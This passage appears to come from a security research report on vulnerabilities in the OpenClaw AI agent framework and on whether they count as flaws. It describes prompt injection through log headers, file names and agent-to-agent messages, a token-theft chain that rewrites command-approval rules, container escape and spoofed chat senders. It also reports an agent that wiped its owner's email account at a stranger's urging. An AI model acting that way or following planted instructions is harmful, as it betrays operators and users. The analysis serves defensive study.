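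As a remedy, OpenClaw's threat model recommends standardising commands and extending the list of blocked ones. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list won't solve the problem, because there are too many ways to write the same command. They propose either making the filter interpret each command as the shell does or running approved programs without a shell.

It is harder to say whether the threat model covered tool dispatch. One entry covers attackers who use prompt injection to change the inputs of a tool call, and it recommends checking those inputs. Such checks would have addressed many of the flaws that auditors found, including file names that led out of the permitted folder. But the threat model treats some existing checks as dependable. In several places it lists the block on requests to internal network addresses as a protection, and it has no entry for bypassing that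 block, although seven of the February advisories describe ways to do so.

### Spoofed senders

OpenClaw's threat model includes an entry for attackers who impersonate someone on the operator's list of approved senders, and it mentions impersonated usernames. It rates the attack as unlikely and lists "channel-specific identity verification" as the existing defence, but this verification was flawed on many channels.

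Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each account a permanent ID and a display name that its owner can change at any time. OpenClaw accepted either when checking a sender against the operator's list of approved users. If the list contained "alice", any user of the same server could change their display name to "alice" and give orders to the agent. On Telegram, OpenClaw accepted usernames, which people can give up and others can then claim. An agent whose operator had approved a friend's username might later take instructions from a stranger.

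The developers had deliberately accepted names for convenience. OpenClaw's automated tests for Telegram checked that a message from an approved username got through. When they fixed the flaw, the developers reversed the test to check that the message is blocked. They also supplied a repair tool that replaces usernames on existing lists with permanent numeric IDs.

Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories with this cause among the 35 on message channels in the February set. In ten more, some adapters accepted webhooks, the automatic messages that a platform's server sends to OpenClaw, without properly checking the signature. The other 12 involved leaked credentials or unsafe text passed to the agent. Message channels account for a quarter of all the advisories, but spoofing, strictly defined, made up only 13 of the 190 in the February set, or 7 per cent. Including the forged webhooks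 raises that to 12 per cent. Nobody has published the same breakdown for all 470.

These figures also don't directly contradict the low likelihood rating, because an advisory shows only that an attack is possible, not that anyone is likely to carry it out. The ease of the attack is stronger evidence against the rating. Changing a display name takes no special skill or access, though the attacker would have to know or guess a name on the list.

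OpenClaw's threat model recommended cryptographic verification where possible, but for Nextcloud Talk and Telegram, the developers only had to remove the code that compared names.

### Attacks missing from the list

The entry on token theft lists malware, device access and exposed backups as methods. Another entry covers attackers who scan the internet for gateways, and cites the local-only address as a defence. Neither covers a web page that reaches the gateway through the operator's browser. Yet OpenClaw had fixed one such flaw, CVE-2026-25253, on 29 January, and MITRE dates its own case of such an attack to 1 February. Oasis Security's ClawJacked attack followed later that month and relied on unlimited password guesses. The threat model recommends rate limits against scanning and floods of messages, but not against password guessing.

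The second gap concerns what callers may do once the gateway has let them in. Programs connect to the gateway in different roles, for instance as an operator or as a node, the process that runs commands on a machine. The threat model treats the gateway as a single checkpoint and has no entry for a caller who gains more authority than its role allows. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a chain of three patched flaws that shows why this matters:

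1. An attacker who can influence the agent gets it to call a tool with a gateway address of the attacker's choosing, which OpenClaw does not check.
2. OpenClaw connects to that address and sends its login token.
3. The attacker logs in to the real gateway with the token, changes the rules on which commands need approval, and then runs commands on the machine.

The last step worked because the gateway let anyone who could run commands on a node also rewrite the rules about those commands. The attack broadly follows the threat model's second chain, from an injected prompt through the approval system to a command, but the attacker changes the approval rules, whereas the threat model describes a disguised command. The paper appears to cite the advisory for CVE-2026-25253 as the source for the first step, although that advisory is about the control page in the browser.

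OpenClaw's trust page lists privilege escalation and access across sessions among the risks that its threat model would cover, but neither has its own entry among the 22 in the model.

The threat model also has no entry for an attacker who escapes the container, although it names the container as a defence against unauthorised commands and warns that some operators don't use one. OpenClaw had already fixed one escape, CVE-2026-24763, in the release of 29 January. The study analyses another. OpenClaw did not check the settings it passed to Docker, the container software, including the list of folders that the container shares with the machine. An attacker who could influence those settings could give the container control over Docker, and through Docker over the machine. The developers fixed this by adding 691 lines of code and removing six. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation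 had depended entirely on Docker's default settings.

The advisory on agent-to-agent messages describes a subtler problem. When one agent sent a message to another, OpenClaw stored it in the same form as a message from the user, so an attacker who had misled the first agent could give the second one instructions that appeared to come from its user. OpenClaw now records where each message came from and adds a label that the language model can read. Only one advisory covers this route, perhaps because few auditors have looked at it, so the count is a poor measure of how important the route is.

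### How far the comparison holds

The number of advisories on a surface depends partly on where researchers look. Between the February and April counts, command policy fell from 24.2 to 16.4 per cent of the total, and the gateway rose from 21.1 to 25.7 per cent. Researchers added 31 command-policy advisories in that time but added more elsewhere, so the smaller share doesn't mean command policy became safer. One productive team can also shift the shares, as AISLE's system probably did with its many access-control findings.

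Repetition also affects the counts. The 119 advisories on message channels are spread over 15 adapters, about eight each, and several adapters contained the same mistake. The gateway's 121 all concern one component. The gateway therefore has far more advisories per component than message channels do, though the totals are nearly equal. It is also where the threat model has its most serious gaps.

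Timing matters less, because at least 84 per cent of the 470 advisories came after the threat model. Only 73 date from 16 February or earlier, though OpenClaw's developers could already have known about the flaws in those that predate the model. A fairer objection is that OpenClaw changed quickly, and some of the later flaws may be in features that didn't exist on 4 February. The study doesn't report when each flaw entered the code. This objection can't apply to web pages reaching the gateway or to container escape, because OpenClaw had patched examples of both before the threat model's date.

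The document is also marked "1.0-draft", and OpenClaw invited anyone to propose additions. It may not have been the project's fullest list either. OpenClaw (2026) created a separate repository for its threat data on 6 February, and ai-hpc's *Lecture 41*, a set of third-party course notes, reports that a draft on the trust site contained 37 threats, six of them critical. The notes list only some of these, including memory poisoning and command injection through MCP servers. The 22-entry document includes neither, although its stated scope covers MCP servers. Container escape and web pages reaching the local gateway aren't among the threats listed in the notes, but they may have been in the full draft. An attack's omission from the 22 entries therefore doesn't prove that nobody at the project had considered it.

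### Later versions

OpenClaw revised the document without adding the missing entries. The version online in late November 2026, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, is still labelled "1.0-draft" and has the same 22 threats, 13 ratings and three chains. It contains nothing on privilege levels, container escape, messages between agents or web pages that reach the local gateway, though OpenClaw had by then fixed flaws of all four kinds.

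Most of the revisions update the descriptions of defences. ClawHub now scans the code of skills, has a language model review them, and requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old. OpenClaw has also built a shared way to grade how reliably a channel identifies a sender, similar to what Suwansathit and colleagues recommended, but individual channels don't fully use it yet. The threat model still rates the likelihood of sender spoofing as low.

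In the first version of OpenClaw's threat model, attackers had 30 seconds to intercept the code that approves a new sender or device. A later correction changed this to one hour for chat senders and five minutes for nodes, but left the date of 4 February and the low likelihood rating unchanged. The rating should probably have changed too, because a chat code is open to interception for 120 times as long as the first version stated.

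The revised diagram may also have introduced an error. It shows the Docker container as the default place to run commands, but according to OpenClaw's security documentation, commands run directly on the machine by default.

The statement of scope also changed. The first version said that nothing was explicitly out of scope. The current version refers readers to a separate policy that excludes, among other things, gateways exposed to the public internet and prompt injection that crosses no other boundary.

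## Why do threat models written by developers leave out attack surface?

The advisories on OpenClaw and the code changes behind them point to several specific causes for the gaps in its threat model. Studies of ordinary software suggest that some of these causes would affect anyone writing a threat model, including people outside the project.

### Assumptions that outlast the original use

OpenClaw began as one person's assistant on that person's machine. Its early security guidance described a personal assistant with a single user and assumed "one trusted operator boundary per gateway". People then began to share gateways, which CertiK lists among the risky ways to deploy the software. OpenClaw's later guidance widens the assumption to "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other", and supports group chats and multiple users.

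The wider assumption changes what some defences have to do. The second trust boundary in OpenClaw's threat model is session isolation, which relies partly on the session key. OpenClaw's *Trust model* describes this key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token", so it doesn't prove that the sender may read the conversation. This hardly matters with one user, but in a company it could affect whether employees can read each other's conversations. OpenClaw now tells anyone who hosts several organisations to run a separate gateway for each.

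CertiK identifies another early assumption, that a connection from the same machine proves who is calling. That was reasonable as long as only the operator's own programs could connect, but the browser attacks showed that web pages could too.

*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) reports that in practice people leave such assumptions implicit. OpenClaw did better by stating the main assumption openly in its guidance. But its threat model doesn't list its assumptions, so readers can't easily tell which threats to reconsider when people use OpenClaw differently.

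### Convenience features that nobody attacked

MITRE suggested in February 2026 that the most dangerous attacks on platforms like OpenClaw may abuse trust, configuration and autonomy, turning ordinary features into entry points. Developers usually test whether a feature works for its intended users, and may not look for what else an attacker could do with it.

Twilio, a phone and messaging service, signs the webhooks it sends so that the receiver can check where they came from. OpenClaw had an option that skipped this check for some local connections. Its documentation described the option as "less secure", but Suwansathit and colleagues consider it incorrect. They also found that OpenClaw's own container tests included a setting that gives the container control of Docker.

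### The sender-identity flaws

Accepting senders by name was also a convenience, and it is the best-documented case. Before the fix, OpenClaw's adapter for Nextcloud Talk checked each sender's permanent ID and changeable display name in this order:

1. If the ID was on the operator's list of approved senders, it accepted the message.
2. If not, it looked for the display name on the same list and accepted the message if it found a match.
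3. Otherwise, it rejected the message.

A stranger who took an approved person's name failed the ID check but passed the name check. The code also recorded whether the ID or the name had matched, so the developers clearly meant to allow matches by name. The Telegram adapter did the same with usernames, ignoring capital letters and the @ sign so that operators didn't have to type them exactly.

The automated test for approved Telegram usernames showed only that the right person could get in, and a stranger who had taken over the username would have passed it too.

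OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) gives the Nextcloud flaw a critical score of 9.3, although it affected only operators who had installed the optional plug-in. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same mistake in 13 advisories, which also cover Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. All the affected platforms document which identifiers are permanent and which can change, but each adapter's developers worked from one platform's documentation and chose the changeable field that people recognise.

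A threat model that goes through the components one by one would probably miss this flaw. For each adapter, the obvious threat is a message from a stranger and the obvious defence is a list of approved senders. Both adapters have the list, so both entries look complete until somebody asks what the adapter compares with it.

| Question | Nextcloud Talk | Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Does the adapter check senders against a list? | Yes | Yes |
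| What did it compare with the list? | Account ID or display name | Numeric ID or username |
| Could a stranger acquire the same value? | Yes, by changing their display name | Yes, once the owner gives up the username |

OpenClaw's threat model has no separate entries for the chat adapters, only a single entry on spoofed senders. An appendix lists six key security files, none of them from a chat adapter. Lusk's technique of comparing parallel routes would have been little help, because so many adapters contained the same mistake.

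Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared check would have prevented all 13 flaws. Each adapter would pass the sender's details to one function, which would compare only permanent identifiers issued by the platform. Each adapter's developers would have to decide which identifier is permanent. They could still get it wrong, but a reviewer could check all their decisions together. A shared function that accepted names would have spread the flaw to every channel, although one repair would then have fixed them all.

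When the developers repaired the Nextcloud Talk adapter, they also removed "name" from the possible results of the check, so TypeScript, the language OpenClaw is written in, now reports an error if any other code still expects a match by name. For Telegram, the repair tool looks up which account holds each approved username and saves that account's number. If a stranger had already claimed a username, the tool would presumably approve the stranger permanently, so operators should check the repaired list.

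A shared identity check wouldn't have stopped every bypass. By 18 March, CertiK had counted more than 60 ways to bypass the lists of approved senders, across more than 20 platforms. Some involved unverified webhooks, and others gave a sender privileges meant for a different kind of conversation.

### Flaws that appear only in combination

Suwansathit and colleagues describe an attack on the gateway that combined three flaws, each based on a different assumption in a different component. The message-sending code accepted a gateway address from callers that it should have treated as untrusted. The code for the agent's tools assumed, by convention, that such addresses were safe. The gateway let anyone who could run commands also change the rules for approving them. Each assumption was reasonable if everyone involved was cooperative, but combining them was dangerous. The LangGraph chain also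 combined two flaws that looked less serious on their own.

A list of threats by component can include every part of an attack that spans several components without showing how the parts connect. OpenClaw's threat model contains three attack chains, but they use only threats already on its list, so a threat missing from the list can't appear in any of them. With 22 threats, there are 9,240 possible sequences of three different threats, too many to check by hand.

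Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single enforcement point with access to the whole request, including who started it, the command and its inputs. They haven't built or tested it. It would probably have stopped the gateway attack, but a mistake in the enforcement point could affect every component.

### Text that a model may treat as an instruction

An agent framework may include a folder name, which most programs treat only as a label, in the text that the model reads. A name worded as a command can then influence what the model does. Suwansathit and colleagues found four advisories of this kind, one each for Slack channel descriptions, headers in logs from the error-monitoring service Sentry, names of linked resources, and file paths.

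OpenClaw's threat model covers instructions hidden in outside content, but its examples are web pages, emails and webhooks. A developer is less likely to think of a log header or a folder name as outside content. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that treating such text as information is the right default in software without a language model.

The threat model also leaves out what a misled agent can change. Its entry on tampering with an agent's configuration rates the remaining risk as medium because the attack "requires local access", but the agent already has that access. A later advisory, recorded by OSV (2026), describes how agents could change their own saved settings through a gateway tool. OpenClaw had tried to block a list of dangerous changes. Version 2026.4.23 instead permits only a short list of harmless ones, so it also blocks changes to settings that nobody had considered.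 According to the advisory, OpenClaw's security model does not treat the language model as trusted, and this check is the boundary between the model and the operator's settings. The threat model's five trust boundaries don't include this boundary.

Suwansathit and colleagues suggest labelling every piece of text with its origin, as OpenClaw now does for messages between agents. The software could then check the origin before allowing a tool call. But a model reads many pieces of text at once, and the software may not be able to identify which of them led to the call.

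### Documents that age faster than the code

OpenClaw took weeks to correct the pairing code lifetime stated in its threat model. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), an outside analysis of the code, gave the right figure on 20 February, but OpenClaw's own document still had the wrong one on 18 March. Edits in March had changed a link and the page's header but not the figure. The wrong figure may have been there from the start, or the developers may have changed the code without updating the document.

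*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) gives four standard questions for the process: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Developers can answer the last question with each new advisory by checking whether the threat model already covered that kind of flaw. OpenClaw invites people to propose new threats, but it doesn't appear to require this check when it fixes a flaw. If it did, the missing entries would probably have been added by November.

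### Studies of ordinary software

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* describes threat modeling as a methodical review of a design to find and correct security problems. The most detailed measurements of what threat models miss come from a study of STRIDE, a method developed at Microsoft. In STRIDE, analysts diagram how data moves through the system, then consider six kinds of threat to its parts: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A catalogue lists more specific threats of each kind.

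In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a digital newspaper system. Ten teams analysed a version without security controls in the first two years, and four teams analysed one with login and access controls in the third. Experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and compared them with the teams' reports.

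| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| Applicable threats that the teams found | 36% | 31% |
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |

In the first two years, the average team found 21 real threats, missed 39 and reported five that were wrong. One team found 53 threats and missed only two, but it also reported 15 wrong ones. Another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students didn't find the method especially hard, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

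The teams left out most of the catalogue even though they had it in front of them, which shows that the task is hard even for people with no attachment to the design. But the students had not built the newspaper system, so the study doesn't show that developers are especially likely to overlook threats in their own systems. It also can't measure omissions like OpenClaw's missing route from the browser to the gateway, because the teams' diagrams were correct and the experts counted only threats in the catalogue. The study had no comparison group, and professionals might do better, although the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly receive.

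One of the study's smaller findings concerns an omission much like the sender-identity flaws. Before using STRIDE, the four teams in the third year had to write requirements for checking users' identities. All four assumed that a check existed, and none explained how the system would reliably link a person to a role. After using STRIDE, the teams called for passwords that are hard to guess and proposed watching for repeated login attempts, a defence that OpenClaw's gateway lacked for local connections. The improvement may have come from STRIDE or from looking at the same system a second time.

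Votipka and colleagues (2018) compared insiders and outsiders more directly in *Hackers vs. Testers*. They interviewed 25 people, some in-house software testers and others independent hackers. The two groups described similar ways of working but got different results, which the researchers attributed largely to differences in experience and security knowledge. The study relied on these accounts and did not have both groups search the same program. If the explanation is right, bringing an experienced attacker into a project should help. Jamieson O'Reilly's work on OpenClaw's threat model may have helped, but it didn't prevent the omissions.

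### MAESTRO, an outsider's threat model

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published Huang's analysis just over two weeks after the date on OpenClaw's threat model. The analysis uses MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the language model to the surrounding ecosystem. Huang lists 39 threats to OpenClaw, compared with 22 in the project's own document, and links most of the 39 to specific files in the code.

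| Attack | OpenClaw's threat model | Huang's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Container escape | No entry | Two entries, both rated high |
| Agent-to-agent messages | No entry | Medium |
| Guessing the gateway's token | No entry | Medium |
| Web pages reaching the local gateway | No entry | No entry |
| Privilege levels inside the gateway | No entry | No entry |
| Spoofed senders | Low likelihood, high impact | Medium |

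Huang's list fills some of the gaps, but it doesn't show that outsiders have better foresight. By 20 February OpenClaw had published dozens more advisories, and a container escape was already public. Huang also missed the browser route to the gateway, although OpenClaw had fixed one such attack three weeks earlier.

Like OpenClaw's developers, Huang sometimes assumed that a defence worked because it existed. The entry on spoofed senders relies on channel-specific verification, even though the critical advisory on Nextcloud Talk had come out three days earlier. In the entry on guessing tokens, Huang writes that failed attempts lead to rate limits and lockouts, but the gateway did not limit guesses from local connections until the ClawJacked fix later that month. Huang also cites a test file as evidence that OpenClaw checks its container settings, but that file runs when developers test the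 software, not when an operator starts a container.

### What developers know and what hindsight hides

OpenClaw's developers were often franker than Huang about missing defences. For four of their 22 threats, they wrote that they had no defence or no specific defence, whereas Huang labels only two of 39 threats as gaps. They also admitted that the command filter had a weakness, which auditors later exploited repeatedly. An outsider can learn about such weaknesses from the code, but only by reading the relevant part.

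A complete list would also be hard to use. In the STRIDE study, the diagrams had an average of 14 elements, and applying the catalogue to every element produced an average of 214 possible threats per diagram. At the teams' average pace, one analyst would have needed up to seven working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest. OpenClaw has 15 chat and phone adapters alone, so its developers had to leave out many threats or group them.

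Some omissions look more careless in hindsight than they were. OpenClaw's command filter recognised several programs that launch other programs, but not BusyBox, which combines many tools in one file. The developers had to write a new module to fix this, and it would be unfair to expect them to have predicted the problem in a two-week threat model. Omitting the sender-identity flaws is harder to excuse, because the platforms' documentation already explained that names can change, as is omitting container escapes and web pages reaching the gateway, because OpenClaw had already fixed such problems.

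Suwansathit and colleagues present their own classification as a forward-looking threat model. Three of its ten attack surfaces had no advisories in their February count but had some by April, which they take as confirmation that the classification had the right scope. The evidence is thin, because the three surfaces gained only six advisories in total. The categories are also so broad that almost any flaw would fit one. For instance, OpenClaw's developers could not have worked out which check to write just from knowing that attacks may occur on the "host operating system".

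## When is a finding a vulnerability, and when is it intended behaviour?

Developers also use their assumptions about trust to decide which reports to accept. An auditor may prove that a stranger's message led an agent to delete files, and the developers may answer that the agent did what they built it to do. They usually agree about what happened but disagree about what the developers had committed to preventing.

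### The developers' case

Remote code execution (RCE), an attacker's ability to run commands on someone else's machine over a network, is a serious flaw in a web server. But an operator who messages OpenClaw from a phone to sort a folder on a laptop at home is also running commands over a network, and installed the agent for that purpose. On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger complains about reports that ignore this difference. His examples include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things".

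The developers therefore ask researchers to show that someone crossed a boundary the project had said it would enforce. OpenClaw's published trust model lists the kinds of finding that its maintainers close without action, and the table gives five of them. The last column gives an example of what would cross a boundary under the same rules, and is not part of OpenClaw's list.

| Finding that OpenClaw closes | Reason | What would cross a boundary |
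|---|---|---|
| Planted text gets the agent to misuse tools it already has | The developers assume that a model can be manipulated | The text also gets the attacker past a login, a tool policy or the sandbox |
| One user of a shared gateway can read another's conversations | Everyone on a gateway is supposed to trust everyone else | Someone without a valid login reads them |
| Commands run without an approval prompt | This is the intended default for a single trusted operator | A command runs without approval after the operator has required it |
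| A gateway reachable only from its own machine lacks a web security header | Other machines can't connect to it | A web page gets into the gateway anyway, as in ClawJacked |
| The gateway automatically approves new devices from chosen networks | The feature is off until an operator lists the networks | The gateway automatically gives such a device an operator's powers |

Some reports on OpenClaw's list are simply mistaken, such as complaints about missing signature checks on a Discord route that isn't in the code.

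The rule on prompt injection has the widest effect, because no developer can yet guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, every version of every agent would have one, and operators couldn't learn from an advisory which update to install. Thacker (2025), who hunts bugs for rewards, used to treat prompt injection as a flaw in its own right, but argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that it is usually the route by which an attack arrives. The flaw to fix is whatever lets the injected text do damage. According to Thacker, confusing the two costs bug hunters money and leads developers to fix the wrong things first. On the Nexus Podcast, Check Point's Shahar Tal similarly advises defenders to "assume the injection is going to happen" and plan for it.

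Developers and researchers therefore agree on much about prompt injection. But under OpenClaw's rule, an injection counts as a vulnerability only if it gets past a restriction, so fewer injections count in a framework with fewer restrictions. Suppose one operator has turned on approval prompts, and injected text runs a command without triggering one. OpenClaw would treat that as a flaw because the attacker bypassed a control. Another operator uses the default set-up, which has no such prompts. The same text can run the same command there without bypassing anything, so this operator has no vulnerability to report despite being in more danger.

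### The same risk in two documents

In their threat model of 4 February 2026, OpenClaw's developers rated direct prompt injection a critical risk and wrote that "Nothing is explicitly out of scope". Yet they close reports that show only a prompt injection.

These positions are compatible because the documents have different purposes. Developers use a threat model to record what could go wrong, including problems that nobody knows how to solve, and a reporting policy to tell researchers which problems they will treat as defects. A risk can therefore appear in the threat model without counting as a defect under the policy. The sentence about scope concerned the analysis rather than bug reports. Steinberger describes the policy as "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", and maintainers can cite it when they close a bad report.

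OpenClaw's statements about running commands are harder to reconcile. In the threat model, the developers called the remaining risk of unauthorised commands critical because commands could run on the operator's machine without a sandbox, and they recommended making the sandbox the default. But in the trust model they defend the existing default, describing running commands on that machine without approval prompts as "intentional UX" (user experience) and "not a vulnerability by itself".

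The sandbox is probably left off for convenience. It keeps an agent away from files that a stranger might want to steal, but the owner often wants the agent to handle those same files. Steinberger writes that some of the hardening has already taken features away from ordinary users. Leaving the sandbox off is defensible for one careful person, but operators then bear a risk that the developers have described as critical, and a researcher who reports harm from it will probably see the report closed.

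The two documents also differ on privacy between users. The threat model relies on session isolation as a trust boundary to keep people from extracting each other's data. According to the trust model, an agent running outside the sandbox can by default list, read and search every conversation on its gateway, "including other users' transcripts". OpenClaw does not accept a report that describes only this default. A reader of only the threat model would expect more separation than the software now provides.

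### The researchers' case

People tend to run software with its default settings. Nobody has measured how many of OpenClaw's operators read its trust model, but scanners found tens of thousands of gateways exposed to the internet, which the documentation warns against. Researchers who test the default set-up are therefore studying what many people use, even if the developers recommend something stricter.

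Declaring an assumption also doesn't protect the people who are harmed when it turns out to be false. Suppose a company gives twenty employees access to one OpenClaw gateway, and one of them asks the agent for help with a letter about medical leave. Under the default setting, a colleague could get an agent on that gateway to find the conversation. OpenClaw's developers could fairly reply that the company should have narrowed the setting or, if the employees didn't trust each other, run separate gateways. The mistake was the company's, but the employee didn't install the agent, had no reason to read its trust model, and has still lost some privacy. The same is true of people who have never used the agent but whose emails are in a mailbox it can open.

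The developers also respond that they can't make one product safe for every use. Steinberger argues that most users never face the threats that arise when people who don't trust each other share an agent. He adds that most of the project's hardening dealt with those threats anyway, because companies had begun to run OpenClaw in production. The developers have therefore fixed more than their original design required, which makes their scope rules look less like an excuse for inaction.

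### Agents of Chaos

The best-known dispute over OpenClaw's intended use concerns *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a February study in which twenty researchers attacked six agents. The team connected the agents to Discord and email, running four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The team reports at least ten significant security breaches.

In one case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after more pressure it offered to reset its whole email account, and Natalie approved this twice. Ash then disabled its own email program, which Chris relied on, and lost access to its mail without properly checking that the secret was gone.

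Steinberger objected that the team ran OpenClaw "in sudo mode", without guardrails or a sandbox, and presented the results as typical. The sudo command gives a program an administrator's powers. He noted that the team had since added a short acknowledgement, which the headlines omitted.

The paper's description of its set-up confirms much of this. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line "in contrast to the default settings", some had sudo rights, and there were no limits on tools. The paper also says, "Our setup does not implement the OpenClaw security recommendations", and calls the tested system "homebrewed". But its abstract mentions none of these changes and refers to "realistic deployment settings". The study's public web page mentions unrestricted access to the command line near the top, but as a feature of the agents rather than a departure from the defaults. Steinberger's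 complaint about the framing is fair to that extent.

His description of the set-up needs some qualification. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine in the cloud, so there was a sandbox of a kind. It protected the researchers' own computers but not the agent's mailbox or files. OpenClaw's optional container, which restricts individual commands, is separate. Broad command-line access is also closer to the default than either side suggests. According to OpenClaw's current trust model, an agent with a single trusted operator can run commands directly on the machine without asking. The default may have been stricter in February, and it doesn't include sudo. Shapira and colleagues list agents' freedom to rewrite their own instructions as one of the special choices they made, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a normal feature of OpenClaw.

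In the case of the deleted email, the mix of people mattered more than these settings. Natalie needed only a place in the chat and an agent that acted on her requests, not an administrator's password. Steinberger's reply to such cases is that anyone who shares an agent shares its tools: "That is the design, not a hidden auth bug." Under OpenClaw's rules he is right, and the maintainers would close a report about Ash. But OpenClaw supports group chats, and an operator who adds the agent to one may not realise that every member can give it orders.

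Shapira and colleagues argue that a single counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, and they deny that they meant to criticise an unfinished product. Their cases show that a shared agent with wide powers can fail badly. The researchers did not try to estimate how often this happens, and their cases don't show that an agent set up as OpenClaw recommends would fail in the same way. Repeating the study with the default settings, once with a single owner and once with guests, could test whether it would.

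### LangGraph and LlamaIndex

Lusk came to accept LangGraph's decision to close one of his reports as "by design". In *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*, he calls this kind of decision "a legitimate position when the behavior is documented". He also considers it reasonable that LlamaIndex's security policy excludes prompt injection, so he did not report the results of a separate experiment with a poisoned document.

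Documentation is a reasonable condition, but LlamaIndex doesn't fully meet it. Developers choose whether an agent receives raw text or a summary. In Lusk's test, the poisoned document misled the agent when it received raw text but not when it received a summary. He found nothing in the documentation about how this choice affects security. LlamaIndex can exclude prompt injection from its bug reports and still tell developers that summaries withstood it better in his test. One experiment with one local model justifies a note in the documentation, though not a general recommendation.

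Lusk gives no details of the LangGraph report, so readers can't judge that refusal. In the case of LangGraph's unsafe loading of saved states, LangChain had documented its assumption that an attacker would need database access, but Porat's chain worked without it. A decision that behaviour is acceptable "by design" depends on other parts of the system working, so developers need to review it when one of those parts proves faulty.

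### Google's developer assistant

Google appears to have changed its mind about a developer assistant that Check Point found in its Agent Development Kit. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, reports that the assistant required no login by default and did not appear in the kit's list of applications, and that an attacker who reached it could take the keys and cloud credentials stored on the same server. Google at first refused to classify this as a bug, but later released what Callahan calls a partial fix and paid Check Point a bounty of $3,133.70.

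These details come from press coverage of Check Point's talk. morphic found no advisory from Google confirming the sequence of events, so Google's reasons for the first refusal are not on record. Callahan also doesn't explain which part of the problem the fix left open.

According to Callahan, the kit's command for deploying an agent to Google's cloud service also published the assistant there, still without a login. Developers could therefore expose the assistant just by following the normal procedure, which undermines the possible defence that it was meant for a developer's own computer, where only the developer could reach it. OpenClaw's maintainers use similar reasoning when they close reports about gateways that accept only local connections.

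Google has since treated comparable flaws as vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2026-4810* describes a missing login in the kit that let a remote attacker run code, including on the cloud service, and that Google fixed in version 1.28.1. This may or may not be Check Point's finding, which had no CVE in early August, according to morphic. On 9 September, Google's cloud division published another record, listed in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026), for a flaw in the kit's web tool for developers. An attacker without a login could run code if a common testing library was installed. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. Google therefore doesn't exclude development tools as a rule, whatever its reason for the first refusal.

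Another report about the kit shows that developers can reject part of a researcher's claim and still make changes. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how outsiders could misuse the AI agents that help maintain the kit's public code repository. Lisichkin reported the problem on 2 June, and Google accepted the report the next day. Its reward panel later declined to pay because the attack "still requires a maintainer to take an action to merge the malicious PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change). Google still hardened the repository and credited Lisichkin. A company decides separately whether a report is valid, whether to pay for it and whether to change anything, so a refused reward is poor evidence that there was no flaw.

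### How MCP starts local servers

It is less clear who should act in the dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because many companies use the standard. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a tool, such as access to a database. Some servers run on the same machine as the agent. To start one, the application runs a command stored in its configuration. It then exchanges messages with the server through the server's standard input and output, a method known as STDIO. MCP's official software libraries run the command they are given.

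This is harmless if the operator wrote the command, since the operator could have typed it anyway, but dangerous if the application lets someone else supply it. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports several ways this can happen. Some products accepted the configuration through a web form that required no login. In the code editor Windsurf, text planted by an attacker could lead to commands running on the user's machine without a click. OX Security says it ran commands on six live platforms, and it lists CVE numbers for ten affected products, two of which share a number.

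OX Security blames the shared design. It asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the protocol, and reports that Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". By OX Security's account, Anthropic regards the way servers start as a secure default and holds the developers of each application responsible for checking the input. These are OX Security's reports of Anthropic's position rather than a statement that Anthropic published. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, the company proposed four remedies:

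- run only servers described in a fixed manifest, instead of any command;
- block high-risk programs by default;
- make developers turn on a "dangerous mode" before an application can build commands from changing input;
- require marketplaces to verify who publishes each server.

Another security company, ARMO, sided with Anthropic. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argues that starting a local server is no more dangerous than running `npm install`, the command developers use to install other people's JavaScript packages. Patch Day Alert replies that this hardly matters once the same kind of flaw has appeared in so many products, and it counts more than 14 CVEs.

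ARMO's comparison with `npm install` works for an operator who chooses and installs a server, but not for a web form that strangers can fill in, because no sensible developer would let strangers choose what the command fetches. But that is an argument against products with such forms, and most applications that use MCP may not have one. OX Security's figure of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper estimate, and its figure of 150 million downloads measures how widely people use the libraries rather than how many systems an attacker could enter. The company also sells a product that detects this pattern in customers' code.

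The repeated mistakes are still a good reason to make the libraries safer. When OX Security published its findings, it listed three of the ten products as patched. The other seven would have been easier to protect if the libraries had made the products' developers choose deliberately. Each product's developers would still have had to install the update, so changing the libraries would not have protected everyone "instantly", contrary to OX Security's claim. Blocking risky programs might also achieve less than the company hopes. Upsonic, a product on its list, already restricted which programs could run, and the researchers got past the restriction by using the options of a permitted program. The "dangerous mode" setting looks more useful, since it would draw attention to the decision without relying on a complete list of bad commands.

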